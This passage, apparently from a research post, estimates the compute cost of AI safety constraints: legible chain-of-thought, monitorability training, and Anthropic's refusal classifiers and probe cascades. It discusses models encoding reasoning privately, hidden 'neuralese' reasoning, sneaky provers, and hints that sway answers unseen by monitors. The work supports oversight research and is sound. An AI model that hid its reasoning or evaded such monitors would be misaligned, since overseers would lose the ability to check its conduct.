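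The formula also reproduces the spans that Villalobos and Atkinson reported. With the published exponents and their limit of six to one in both directions, the useful range runs from 79% of the optimal size down to 15%. Over that range, training compute rises by 1.2 OOM and inference compute falls by 0.7 OOM, matching their table. The average is 1.7 OOM of training per OOM of inference saved, but the rate rises from one sixth at the start of the range to six at the end. With the corrected exponents, the spans shrink to about 1.0 and 0.6 OOM.

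One of their examples fits less well. They write that overtraining could match Chinchilla with one order of magnitude less inference compute for two orders of magnitude more training compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so this means matching it with 7 billion parameters. Under the published values of the Chinchilla fit, this would take only 2.8 times the training compute, partly because that fit implies Chinchilla was larger than optimal. A version with more decimal places, which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla paper's source files, gives a factor of 7.6. Under the corrected fit, no amount of data would be enough. The three fits use nearly the same data but disagree this much because 7 billion parameters is close to the minimum size that can match Chinchilla, and estimates of retraining compute near that minimum are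 not very reliable.

Many developers now work in or near that region. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that recent models with downloadable weights had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, and that this ratio had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Twenty times the Chinchilla ratio is about 400 tokens per parameter. A model trained at that ratio is about a third the size of the compute-optimal model with the same loss. Halving its size at the same loss would take about 8 times the training compute by the published exponents and 76 times by the corrected ones, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 times for halving a compute-optimal model.

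However, models vary widely in how many tokens they are trained on per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists about 39 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 554 for its Qwen2.5-32B. By the same arithmetic, Meta could offset k = 2 for the Llama model with about 1.5 to 1.7 times the training compute, but retraining is hardly an option for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table counts mixture-of-experts models by active parameters, which puts DeepSeek-V3 at 400 and Kimi K2 at 484. The formula may not apply to these models, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense ones.

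Using one ratio of tokens to parameters for models of such different sizes is defensible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the optimal ratio changes with training compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it hardly changes when α and β are nearly equal. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio falls by about 6% with the corrected exponents but rises by 25% with the published ones.

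### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models supplied what was missing in 2023, because their developers train them to use long chains of thought and often let users set the length. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much extra training compute would improve scores as much as reasoning does. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the answer was about 9 times as much as GPT-4o used, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude,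 estimates of this gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

Only part of that tenfold gain counts toward s, because the rest comes from the additional training, which a safety constraint on inference leaves in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough separation because users can run it with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If two equal factors multiply to 10, each is about 3.2, or half an OOM.

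Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which is 1 to 1.3 OOM. Dividing by half an OOM of training gives an s of 2 to 2.6, and a capability loss for k = 2 of 1.3 to 1.4. This calculation is not in the original, but it suits the conversion better than anything from 2023. Both sides of the comparison use the same trained model, so token count is a fair measure of compute, apart from the extra compute attention needs for long texts.

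The inputs are uncertain, though. If the total gain were 100 instead of 10, the same steps would give an s of 1 to 1.3, and if there were no gain, s would be infinite. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed in those terms, and it ignored every other improvement between the models it compared. The figure is also an average over the range from no thinking to a great deal of it. A constraint that doubles the length of reasoning at a fixed budget removes the last half of the thinking, which usually adds less than the first, so the true s at that point is probably higher and the capability loss lower. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago.

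A more recent estimate, from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), compares different models by combining published benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team and aimed to test whether legal limits on training compute would still work if developers could use inference instead. It sorts models into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and by the number of tokens they wrote on the benchmark, then averages the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

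On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) and calls it consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 OOM, and a difference of 1.4 OOM would require about 2.8 million tokens. Either the token counts or the 1.4 figure, which the post repeats in its summary and conclusions, must be wrong. For k = 2, 1.16 OOM gives a capability loss of 1.82 and 1.4 OOM gives 1.64, so the error matters less than the other uncertainties.

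One weakness is the width of the bands. Two models in bands whose centres are one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM in training compute, and for most closed models the training compute is itself an outside estimate. Selection bias is probably a bigger problem. A model with relatively little training compute has to be good to get into the top ten, and it will tend to be newer, with better data and better reasoning training. It then needs fewer tokens than an older model with the same training compute, which makes inference look like a better substitute for training than it is. On a second benchmark, which tests reasoning over long documents, the post reports an exchange rate of about 1 OOM of tokens for 1 OOM of training compute, with the same weaknesses.

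### Tokens and FLOP

Ruiloba Portilla counts inference in tokens and lists this as a limitation. A token from a small model takes less compute than one from a large model, and models with less training compute are usually smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about 3.2 times less compute per token. The smaller models generate 14.4 times as many tokens but use only about 4.6 times as much compute, so s falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The same adjustment lowers the headline figure from 1.4 to 0.9.

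The conversion compares two models with the same inference budget per query, so it needs the figure in FLOP. An s of 0.66 would make the capability loss for k = 2 about 2.9. That seems too high for a benchmark of science questions, and the selection of newer small models may well explain it. But counting tokens biases the estimate towards a small capability loss, while the selection biases it the other way, and the published data are not enough to determine how nearly the two biases cancel.

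The square-root rule also fails for many current models. The same post compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. A token from the smaller model therefore takes about 71% as much compute as one from the larger. This difference is only 0.15 OOM, so comparing token counts without adjusting for model size is almost good enough for this pair. The post estimates that the larger model took nine times the training compute, from which the square-root rule would predict a difference of nearly 0.5 OOM.

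Comparing these two models removes most of the differences in age and method, and it shows that which model gains more from longer reasoning depends on the task. Both have settings for reasoning effort, so Ruiloba Portilla could measure how many points each gained from longer reasoning. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

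The 5.15 is a ratio between two models' inference slopes, not an exchange rate between training and inference. The exchange rate, s, is the points gained on a result from an OOM of training, divided by the points gained on the same result from an OOM of inference. Hypothetically, if ten times the training added 12 points and ten times the reasoning added 10, s would be 1.2. The appendix describes how to compute both kinds of slope from the gpt-oss runs, but the post charts only the ratio between the inference slopes. Each inference slope is based on only two data points, low effort and high effort, and the ratio becomes very large when the smaller model gains almost nothing.

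If the SciCode result is real, a constraint that halved both models' reasoning would lower the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller model's. Unless extra training compute also adds about five times as many points for the larger model, the same overhead would convert to a much larger training multiple for that model. An estimate of what a constraint takes away should therefore use the slope for the constrained model at its normal budget. Villalobos and Atkinson, like Ruiloba Portilla, asked instead how far extra inference can raise a weaker model's score. On SciCode, extra inference would raise it only a little.

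Larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, which suggests that inference is a worse substitute for training on those tasks. Ruiloba Portilla draws the opposite conclusion from this finding. But for inference to replace training, the model with less training has to catch up by reasoning for longer, and these are the tasks on which it gained least. The simplified mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* also suggests that inference substitutes less well on such tasks. Ord observes that inference helps most on tasks that take people a long time, which is compatible with both the evidence and the simplified model, provided the AI model is already strong enough to use the time.

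### Rates for different tasks

| Task | s | Capability loss for k = 2 (arithmetic) | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, well short of perfect play | 1.2–1.6 | 1.5–1.8 | Jones; Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Hex, close to perfect play | 0.7 | 2.7 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming, few submissions allowed | 1.45 | 1.6 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming, every attempt checked | 1.5–2 | 1.4–1.6 | Villalobos and Atkinson, partly extrapolated |
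| Mathematics and science, longer reasoning by one model | 2–2.6 | 1.3–1.4 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Science questions, comparing different models | 0.66–1.4 | 1.6–2.9 | Calculated from Ruiloba Portilla, and the post's own figure |
| Tasks on which reasoning doesn't help | very large | about 1 | Epoch AI |

For a constraint on written reasoning in mathematics or science, the best single choice for s is about 2, with 1.2 as a cautious lower value. Doubling inference compute is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.4, or by 1.8 at the cautious value. For programming tasks with a reliable test, 1.5 is reasonable. For a system that depends on search and already does nearly as well as the task allows, s could be below 1.

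On some tasks, reasoning brings little or no improvement, so there is no gain to convert into training compute. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had pairs of models. GeoBench, where a model has to guess where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction showed barely any. OpenAI likewise reported little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. Benchmarks lean towards questions with checkable answers, where reasoning helps most, so the share of ordinary use that gains nothing may well be higher than 10%.

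Substitution also stops at limits that have little to do with the task. An agent can't search fewer than one position, a shrinking model reaches the minimum size in the Chinchilla formula, and extra samples or longer reasoning eventually stop helping. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* models this last limit by adding a fourth term to the loss, which falls as the number of samples grows. Its formula was fitted to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters. More samples can shrink the fourth term towards zero but don't change the terms for parameters and data, so eventually only a larger model or more training data will lower the loss much further.

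Some ways of using more inference compute do even worse. The newest measurement of this kind, from October 2026, is for the looped model in *There Is No Free Loop*. After 0.15 billion tokens of further training, its counterpart without the loop needed only 0.90 times as many tokens to match it, so the loop was doing harm. By 5 billion tokens the ratio had risen to 1.18, but even then the loop saved at best under 2% of training compute for 16% more inference compute. In that best case s would be nearly 9, and under less favourable ways of counting there is no saving.

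Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining techniques would rarely stretch the total beyond 2 or 3 OOM, except on tasks where checking an answer takes little compute. Ruiloba Portilla later found that scores still level off as reasoning gets longer, for models released in every half-year period. But on most of the benchmarks examined, the number of tokens at which scores peak has grown, so newer models can use more reasoning before it stops helping. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend.

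Judging by the same data, retraining is becoming a less practical response. Relative to the compute-optimal size for their training budgets, models have shrunk by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months. This trend brings them closer to the size at which further overtraining can't offset an overhead.

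## The cost of longer and more legible reasoning

An exchange rate is useful only once someone has measured k. For written reasoning, the obvious way to measure k is to count tokens, but a token count omits some of the compute and all of the latency, and it gives k only if accuracy is the same with and without the constraint.

### Tokens, attention and waiting

A model that writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 10,000 makes 50% more forward passes, and attention adds to that. By the formula given earlier, a model with a width of 4,096 needs about 20% more than its basic compute for a text of 10,000 tokens and 31% more for one of 15,000, which brings the overhead to 1.63. The gap widens with length. Doubling the reasoning from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens multiplies the compute by 2.3, and doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by 3. (Wider models spend a smaller share on attention,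 as do models in which some layers look only at nearby tokens.)

Longer reasoning also increases waiting time. A model generates tokens one after another because each depends on those before it, so at a hypothetical 100 tokens per second, the longer reasoning takes 150 seconds instead of 100. For an agent that reasons before each of 300 steps, the extra 50 seconds per step adds up to more than four hours. Repeated sampling with the same compute overhead adds almost no delay because the samples can run in parallel. A compute multiple treats longer reasoning and repeated sampling as equal, so the delay needs to be reported separately.

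A model reads much faster than it writes because it can process a whole prompt at once, which matters for rules that make it reason over a written safety policy before it answers. Suppose the policy is 2,000 tokens long and the model writes 200 tokens about it. k is then 1.22 for a query that would otherwise take 10,000 tokens, and 5.4 for one that would take 500. Most of the increase comes from reading the policy, which the developer can largely avoid by processing the policy once and storing the result, or by training the model to remember it. With only the 200 written tokens left, k falls to about 1.02 for the long query and 1.4 for the short one.

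### Gross and net overhead

Suppose an unconstrained model reaches 70% accuracy on a test with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model that has to reason legibly needs 15,000 tokens to match it. Ignoring attention, k is 1.5, and the training equivalent (here the capability loss) ranges from 1.22 at s = 2 to 1.5 at s = 1. Counting attention raises these figures to 1.28 and 1.63.

The comparison gets harder if the readable version is also more accurate. Suppose it scores 73% with its 15,000 tokens. The gross overhead is still 50%, but the unconstrained model would also have needed extra tokens to reach 73%. If it would have needed 13,000 in total, the net overhead is a factor of 15,000/13,000, or about 1.15, and the training equivalent is only a factor of 1.07 to 1.15.

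Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability is Trainable*, report enough numbers to try this on a real method. Monitorability means that someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is going to do. For each question x, their method has the model write n chains of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output, o₁ to oₙ. The reward for a chain is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

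where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is high when an output is much more probable after its own chain than after the other chains for the same question. A chain that could have led anywhere earns nothing.

The training concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the chains. A second term, with a budget set by the researchers, penalises changes in what the model does after a given chain, which discourages it from turning the reasoning into a private code. The training does not use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

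Anwar and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a tight and a looser budget. They tested it on GPQA Diamond with the answer choices removed, on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) and on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each cell in the middle columns gives values for the original model, the tight budget and the looser budget, in that order.

| Benchmark | Median tokens of reasoning | Accuracy | Token ratio (arithmetic) | Capability loss, looser budget (arithmetic) |
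|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 881, 964, 1,269 | 50.4%, 50.8%, 49.6% | 1.09, 1.44 | 1.20–1.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 258, 272, 347 | 78.6%, 78.6%, 79.0% | 1.05, 1.34 | 1.16–1.34 |
| AIME | 2,646, 2,816, 3,331 | 77.9%, 78.3%, 80.8% | 1.06, 1.26 | 1.12–1.26 |

Accuracy hardly changes on the first two benchmarks, so the token ratio is a fair estimate of k there. However, compute depends on the mean length and the paper gives medians, so the true k is higher if the training mainly lengthened the longest chains. On AIME, the looser budget may have improved the answers, in which case k is below 1.26.

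The benefit was small, because the original model already scored well. A language model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two. With the looser budget it rose from 3.79 to 3.84 on GPQA Diamond. Nearly all of that came from coverage, which went from 3.67 to 3.75, while legibility must have stayed at about 3.9. The extra 44% of tokens therefore made the reasoning slightly more complete and left it about as readable as before. (A second table in the paper scores what seem to be the same trained models almost 0.2 lower, so scores from the two tables shouldn't be mixed.)

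A second experiment shows the difference between gross and net more clearly. Anwar and colleagues first trained the model to reason briefly, penalizing long responses to questions it got right every time, and then applied their monitorability training. After 100 steps of the brevity training, the model used 1,583 tokens on AIME and scored 60.8%. The tight version of the monitorability training raised these figures to 1,994 tokens and 69.8%.

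The gross overhead is 26%. But interpolating between the compressed model and the original, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, gives about 2,070 tokens for 69.8% accuracy. The net k is then 0.96, so the more monitorable reasoning added no net overhead. With the looser budget, the gross overhead is 53% and the net k is about 1.10. These figures are rough because each accuracy, measured on 60 problems, is uncertain by several percentage points, and because the interpolation uses two differently trained models. Ideally, the curve would come from one model run with different token limits.

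The same data show why a loss of accuracy can't be converted without a curve. Moving from the compressed model back to the original adds about four points on GPQA Diamond and takes 2.4 times the tokens. On AIME, gaining four points takes only about 13% more tokens. A constraint that lowered accuracy by four points would therefore have a k of about 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.13 on AIME. The k of 2.4 implies less extra training compute than it seems to, because inference is a poor substitute for training on a test where so many extra tokens add so few points. This means a high k goes with a high s, and both have to come from the same task.

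### Is longer reasoning easier to monitor?

A rule that requires more reasoning is based on the assumption that longer reasoning is easier to check. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found some evidence against this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They followed two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The models were rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, with no reward for being easy to monitor.

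To measure monitorability, Xiong and colleagues put misleading hints into test questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. A second model then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. A score of 1 would mean the second model caught every case of influence and raised no false alarms.

Most of the improvement came early. The score's peak gain in the first 300 steps was 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data, and the next 500 steps changed that peak by −0.04 to +0.09. Data that taught the models to follow detailed instructions helped most, even when the researchers added it after the other training. But the smaller model became much worse at other tasks when it trained on instructions alone.

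Xiong and colleagues also varied the maximum response length when training the smaller model on mathematics. The average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the models with higher limits were slightly more capable. The score fell most on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, and hardly at all on general questions. If shorter reasoning is easier to monitor, a developer could improve oversight and save compute at once. But the paper gives the length limits but not the number of tokens the models wrote, so we can't compute k from it.

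Anwar and colleagues found higher scores with longer reasoning, but the two papers measure different properties. A long chain has more room to include every step, which raises coverage, but it also makes it easier to miss a single sentence acknowledging that the model followed a hint.

Longer reasoning can also bring very little benefit. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b judged everyday ethical disputes. After 50 steps of their training, its reasoning had grown from 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error. By step 100 the reasoning had reached 109 sentences, and the researchers chose step 50 after seeing this. Measured in sentences, the overhead is a factor of 1.9 at step 50 and 3.3 at step 100. These are gross figures because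 the disputes had no agreed right answers against which to measure accuracy.

### Legibility without extra length

Researchers first measured the drawback of readable reasoning as a loss of accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions first got longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, then became largely unintelligible. Human judges with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at spotting mistakes.

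The alternative was a game between two models. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover was rewarded for writing solutions the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check. But the helpful solutions remained less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

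Those two numbers give a lower limit on the number of attempts, but they don't determine k. Suppose each of the legible model's attempts at a problem had an independent 60% chance of success, and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. At least one of two attempts would then succeed 84% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 1.8 attempts on average. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so the true number is higher. But the legible solutions may well have been shorter, and neither paper gives their length.

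Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could keep its reasoning separate from its proof that the answer is correct, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained one model, the solver, only to be right. A second model of the same size, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check and has to keep the same answer. On 1,024 test problems the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the older method scored 22.3%. (They note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the gap.)

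The translator replaces a loss of accuracy with extra compute per query. Kim and Lee report no token counts, but the structure of the system sets rough limits on k. If a solution is n tokens long and its translation is m tokens long, the solver writes n tokens, and the translator reads n and writes m. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, so k is 2 + m/n. The translations became shorter during training. If they ended up no longer than the solutions, k is between 2 and 3, and the capability loss is between 1.41 and 3, depending on k and s. The wait at most doubles, because reading takes little time.

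A developer can greatly reduce this overhead by translating only the answers that somebody is going to check. Translating one answer in twenty lowers k to between 1.05 and 1.10. However, the translation shows that an answer is correct and may contain nothing about how the solver reached it, so it is little help to someone looking for bad intentions in the reasoning. Kim and Lee also didn't test their translations on people.

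The original reasoning has to be readable for that purpose, and whether this requirement takes extra compute depends on what unreadable reasoning does for the model. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes drifted into strings of unrelated words before giving a clear answer. If these strings were an efficient private language, a model forbidden to use them would need much more compute to perform as well.

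Jose's evidence suggests otherwise. In 100 attempts per question by one model, QwQ, the average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero (0.061). When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and made the model answer, wrong answers rose by 36%, so the text after that point did help the model. As one commenter pointed out, the help could have come from readable steps mixed in with the nonsense.

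Some of the illegible reasoning came from a faulty set-up. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company. The share of highly illegible chains fell from 20% to zero, and correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Jose accepted that the original host had probably contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. For this model, at least, there is no sign that readable reasoning makes performance worse.

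Reinforcement learning can still produce strange text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes models that were trained on mathematics and reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens, usually alongside a small amount of readable reasoning that solved the problem. If the nonsense is padding, a rule against it would shorten the reasoning, and k would be less than 1. An earlier experiment that Jose cites gives a less favourable estimate, because training on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by 3–4%. If those are percentage points, recovering them would take at least twice as many tokens on a curve as flat as the one for GPQA Diamond.

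### Smaller models that write more

A model that can do less in each forward pass has to write down more of its reasoning. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia consider training small models to reason at great length for safety, so that little of the reasoning stays hidden. They reject the idea because they expect it to be too expensive.

The multiplier on compute per query, k, is the factor by which tokens increase divided by the factor by which model size shrinks. If a model a quarter of the size needs four times the tokens for the same accuracy, k is 1 and compute per query is unchanged. If it needs eight times the tokens, k is 2 and the training-compute equivalent is a factor of 1.41 to 2.

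Measured exchange rates suggest that a much smaller model would be well past that point. With s from 1 to 2, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10 to 100 times the inference compute to keep up. By the square-root rule, it uses about 3.2 times less compute per token, so it would have to write 32 to 316 times as many tokens. Even in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, which probably favors the smaller models, those models used several times the compute. If the budget per query can't grow, the capability loss is equivalent to a tenfold cut in training compute, whatever the value of s.

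That calculation assumes the developer at least saves training compute, which Karthik and colleagues doubt. They argue that a small model would have to learn its long reasoning through reinforcement learning, which scales far worse than pre-training, so it would take far more compute to train than a larger model of the same ability. They give no figures, so the extra training compute remains unquantified. They also point out that some tasks, such as recalling facts, gain little from written-out reasoning, so the extra tokens would be wasted on them.

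Their own proposal lets a full-sized model stop early on easy tokens. At every fifth layer, a small added component determines whether the model has done enough computation to predict the next token. Training first teaches the model to stop where its prediction already matches the final layer's, and a later stage is meant to reward stopping sooner. With less hidden computation available, the model should have to write out more of its reasoning.

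So far they have tested only the first stage, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 50 mathematics problems. Their preferred setting skipped 6.4% of the layers and lowered a coherence score assigned by GPT-5 from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4%, but coherence fell to 1.1. They hope that skipping layers will save more compute than the rest of the method adds. The method is intended to make models write more, but skipping 6.4% of the work allows only about 7% more tokens before k exceeds 1. They report neither accuracy nor token counts for these settings, so the actual k is unknown.

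### Compressed and hidden reasoning as the baseline

All these overheads depend on what the developer would have done without the constraint, which might have been to compress the model's reasoning. After 200 steps of Anwar and colleagues' compression training, the median chain on GPQA Diamond shrank from 881 tokens to 261, and accuracy dropped by six points. On AIME, the median chain shrank from 2,646 tokens to 1,255, and accuracy dropped by 19 points.

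A developer under a rule against such training would use 3.4 times the tokens on GPQA Diamond, but also get better answers. To find k, someone would have to use the tokens the compressed model saves to make it equally accurate, for instance by taking a majority vote over three short attempts. The paper doesn't test whether this would recover the six points. If it did, the rule would increase the compute needed for the same accuracy. On AIME, the saved tokens are enough for only one more attempt, and a vote between two attempts is no better than a single one. Unless the developer has a good way to choose between them, k on AIME is probably below 1, which means the rule adds no compute at equal accuracy.

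A developer could also compress the reasoning and repair it afterwards with Anwar and colleagues' monitorability training. They show that this restores part of the lost monitorability while keeping most of the reduction in tokens. But stopping the compression halfway does nearly as well. On GPQA Diamond, 200 steps of compression followed by the looser repair gave 384 tokens, 46.6% accuracy and a monitorability score of 3.66. Stopping after 100 steps without any repair gave 367 tokens, 46.5% and 3.62. On MMLU-Pro, the two methods reached the same accuracy and almost the same score, using 119 tokens with repair and 115 without. At equal accuracy, k for the repaired model is therefore 1.03 to 1.05 relative to a model that was simply compressed less. The extra tokens mainly improved the worst chains on GPQA Diamond, raising their score from 3.34 to 3.44.

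The other alternative is a model that reasons in its internal activations and writes little or nothing down. Karthik and colleagues call this "neuralese" and worry that developers will soon switch to it, but they don't measure how much compute it would save. The closest measured case is the looped model in *There Is No Free Loop*, which adds computation inside the network without adding text. It saved almost no training compute, so compared with that model, requiring written reasoning adds almost nothing to the training compute needed.

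If a better-designed hidden-reasoning model reached the same accuracy with a third of the compute, the rule would have a k of 3 and a capability loss of 1.7 to 3, even though the written reasoning was no longer than before.

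## The cost of extra refusal checks

Some safety constraints add a second system beside the model and leave the model's reasoning alone. A refusal check is a classifier that reads a query, or the answer to it, and blocks anything it judges dangerous. Answers that pass the check are the same as they would have been without it, so k needs no correction for accuracy. (A model's own reasoning about a safety policy counts as written reasoning instead.)

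The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added 23.7% to inference compute, and its successor, from January 2026, adds about 1%.

### What the classifiers read and when they run

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. An input classifier reads the whole prompt and outputs its verdict as a single token. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output classifier stores its intermediate results, so it processes each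 token only once.

Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they guarded. To estimate the overhead, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They then multiplied the tokens each model would process by Anthropic's list prices.

The 23.7% is therefore a ratio of prices, not of FLOP. Every token of the exchange passes once through Sonnet and once through a Haiku classifier, so the FLOP overhead is roughly Haiku's parameter count divided by Sonnet's, and Anthropic publishes neither. The two measures differ mainly because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and the classifiers output almost nothing. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the input price is proportional to compute, 23.7% of the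 price corresponds to about 27% of the FLOP. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in s, so the published figure is good enough to convert.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt and then the answer, in batches as the model writes it, so it can judge each part of the answer in light of the question. This version used 50% more compute than the previous system. The paper attributes the increase to reading the answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

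That can't be the whole explanation if traffic still looks as it did in 2025. Answers made up only 3% of the tokens then, so reading them with a larger model should have added about 3% at most. The rest might come from the classifier returning to the conversation for each new batch, or from traffic with longer answers. The 2025 estimate didn't include these repeated returns, because it assumed that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete.

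Checks add little waiting time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small classifier can read the prompt while the main model is reading it, so it needn't delay the first word of the answer. A separate classifier that checks the answer as it is generated lags by at least one forward pass.

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

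*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems on a scale where the previous generation costs 100:

| System | Relative cost | Traffic the full classifier reads | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | all | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | all | 0.038% |
| Small model screens first | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe screens first | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

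The bottom two rows are cascades, in which a cheap screen looks at everything and passes on only what seems suspicious. A screen can afford many false alarms, because the user never notices them unless the full classifier agrees. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a cascade as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the screen per query, c₂ is the cost of the full classifier and f is the fraction of harmless queries that the screen passes on. (Harmful queries are too rare to affect the total.)

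In the third system, the screen was a model about a third the size of the full classifier. With c₂ set to 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The screen accounts for 77% of that, as the paper reports. Better screening could hardly have helped, because a screen that passed nothing on would still have used a third of the full classifier's compute.

Much of the saving in that row came from moving the full classifier to Claude Haiku 4.5 and improving how Anthropic ran it, rather than from the cascade. Those changes cut the classifier's cost to a third. Combined with the cascade, they should have made the system 6.9 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone, but the reported factor is 5.4. Either the published inputs are heavily rounded or the cascade saved less in practice than the formula predicts.

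The last system removes nearly all of the screen's added computation by reusing the model's activations, the intermediate results the model already computes as it processes and generates text. A linear probe calculates a score as a weighted sum of these activations, using learned weights. In the paper's example, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The guarded model itself uses about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

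Setting c₁ to zero and f to 5.5% gives a cost of 0.055, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433. That matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 almost exactly. Most of the drop comes from making the screen free, which would have lowered the cost to 6.4 even if the screen had still passed on 10% of traffic.

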